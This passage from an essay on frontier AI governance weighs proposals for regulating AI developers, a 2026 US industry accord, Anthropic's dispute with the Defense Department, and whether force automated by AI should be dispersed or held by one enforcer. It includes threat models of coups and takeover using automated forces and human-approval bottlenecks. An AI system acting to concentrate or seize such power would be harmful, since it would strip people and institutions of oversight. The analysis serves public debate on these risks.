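The charge is harder to apply to other parts of the plan. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that compliance should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would more likely ask for one mild national law and immunity. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses a different developer's blueprint, which would write several state laws into federal law and then bar the states from going further.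 Mowshowitz himself complains that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate".

Critics can also support regulation without trusting its sponsors. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and Noah (2026) argued in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that AI companies should not design the rules. New York's switch from political bank charters to open ones suggests how to judge the result. A blocking power would resemble the open system if it were tied to published tests, but letting officials make exceptions would give them something valuable to sell.

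The Trump administration chose a voluntary route, and Amodei's blocking power remains a proposal. In September the administration announced an accord with leading companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, while the White House considered making the terms binding.

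In any case, it would restrain companies, not the army. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, while OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department.

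Here a supplier refused, as soldiers once did. A government can replace one supplier with a competitor, so a lone refusal achieves about as much as group A resisting alone in Weingast's game. The department also had a serious argument, because voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and a company that decides what an elected government's army may do has the kind of private veto that consolidated control of force is meant to end.

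### Dispersal or a public enforcer

People who favor dispersal can argue that the historical case for a single army no longer holds. Unified force was tolerable where civilians could refuse to fight, work or pay. If machines make those refusals harmless to a ruler, only other holders of force can stop a ruler who breaks the rules. Several independent AI developers, with different owners and locations, would at least give an opposition somewhere to seek help. Mistakes would also be easier to survive because a flaw in one system would not affect them all.

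Supporters of a strong public enforcer can reply that parity deters only attackers who expect retaliation. A small group that releases a virus may hope to avoid being identified, or may not care. If 20 organizations hold a dangerous capability and each has an independent 1 percent chance of disastrous misuse in a year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 18 percent. Private AI-operated forces could also come to rule local areas alongside politicians who find them useful, as Colombia's paramilitaries did. And a court can't hold the strongest company to the same law as its customers unless somebody can compel that company to obey.

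With those invented figures, a single enforcer is safer if its chance of disastrous misuse is well below 18 percent a year. But a country can recover from many accidents and crimes, while a ruler with automated soldiers and no rivals might never have to leave. Someone who gives that outcome enough weight will prefer dispersal even if it carries a higher yearly risk of disaster.

One possible compromise follows the example of Genoa's podestà, who had enough soldiers to stop a clan's attack but too few to rule the city. An AI regulator could have the power to halt a training run or cut off a data center without commanding any weapons. The army would answer to someone else, and a court could review the regulator's orders. This would fail if one developer became too powerful for the regulator to stop, just as the podestà could not protect a weak clan from a rival more than twice as strong. The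 army's machines would still need a separate restraint.

The reconciled account adds a reason to settle those restraints early. While an army still needs human soldiers, some of them might support a legislature that demands control over the army's software. After automation, the legislature would have to ask the commander for a concession.

### No enforcer above states

A country that solves these problems at home still faces other countries. No organization can compel both the United States and China to obey a ruling, so peace between them depends on the same calculation that restrained the two specialists in violence.

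Automation changes that calculation. In the original example, where each specialist would lose 30 in a war, fighting was attractive only to a specialist whose chance of winning exceeded 80 percent. If machines replace soldiers and each side's losses fall to 10, that threshold falls to 60 percent. But losses could just as well rise, since automated weapons may destroy more. Rapid progress adds the danger that a country that expects to fall behind will attack while it still can.

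In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Amodei welcomed a hotline for AI incidents that the White House arranged with China in September 2026. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The 2024 statement covers only nuclear weapons, and neither country has set itself a strict rule for other weapons. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not mean that a person must approve each shot. A 2022 Chinese paper defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that they include only machines nobody can stop once they have started. Compliance is also hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for permission to fire looks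 the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other.

Some people would extend the concentration reading to the whole world and put an international body in charge of the most dangerous AI. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan. It offered to give up its bombs once international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed over who would disarm first, as talks between the two specialists would. A world enforcer would also have no foreign rivals to restrain it, and its opponents would have no other country to flee to.

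A strict agreement on human control would still help inside each country, because it would keep some people in a position to refuse. The number of those people also matters. If one operator approves strikes for a thousand drones, an army of 100,000 drones needs only 100 operators, and a leader planning a coup would have to find 100 people willing to approve the strikes.
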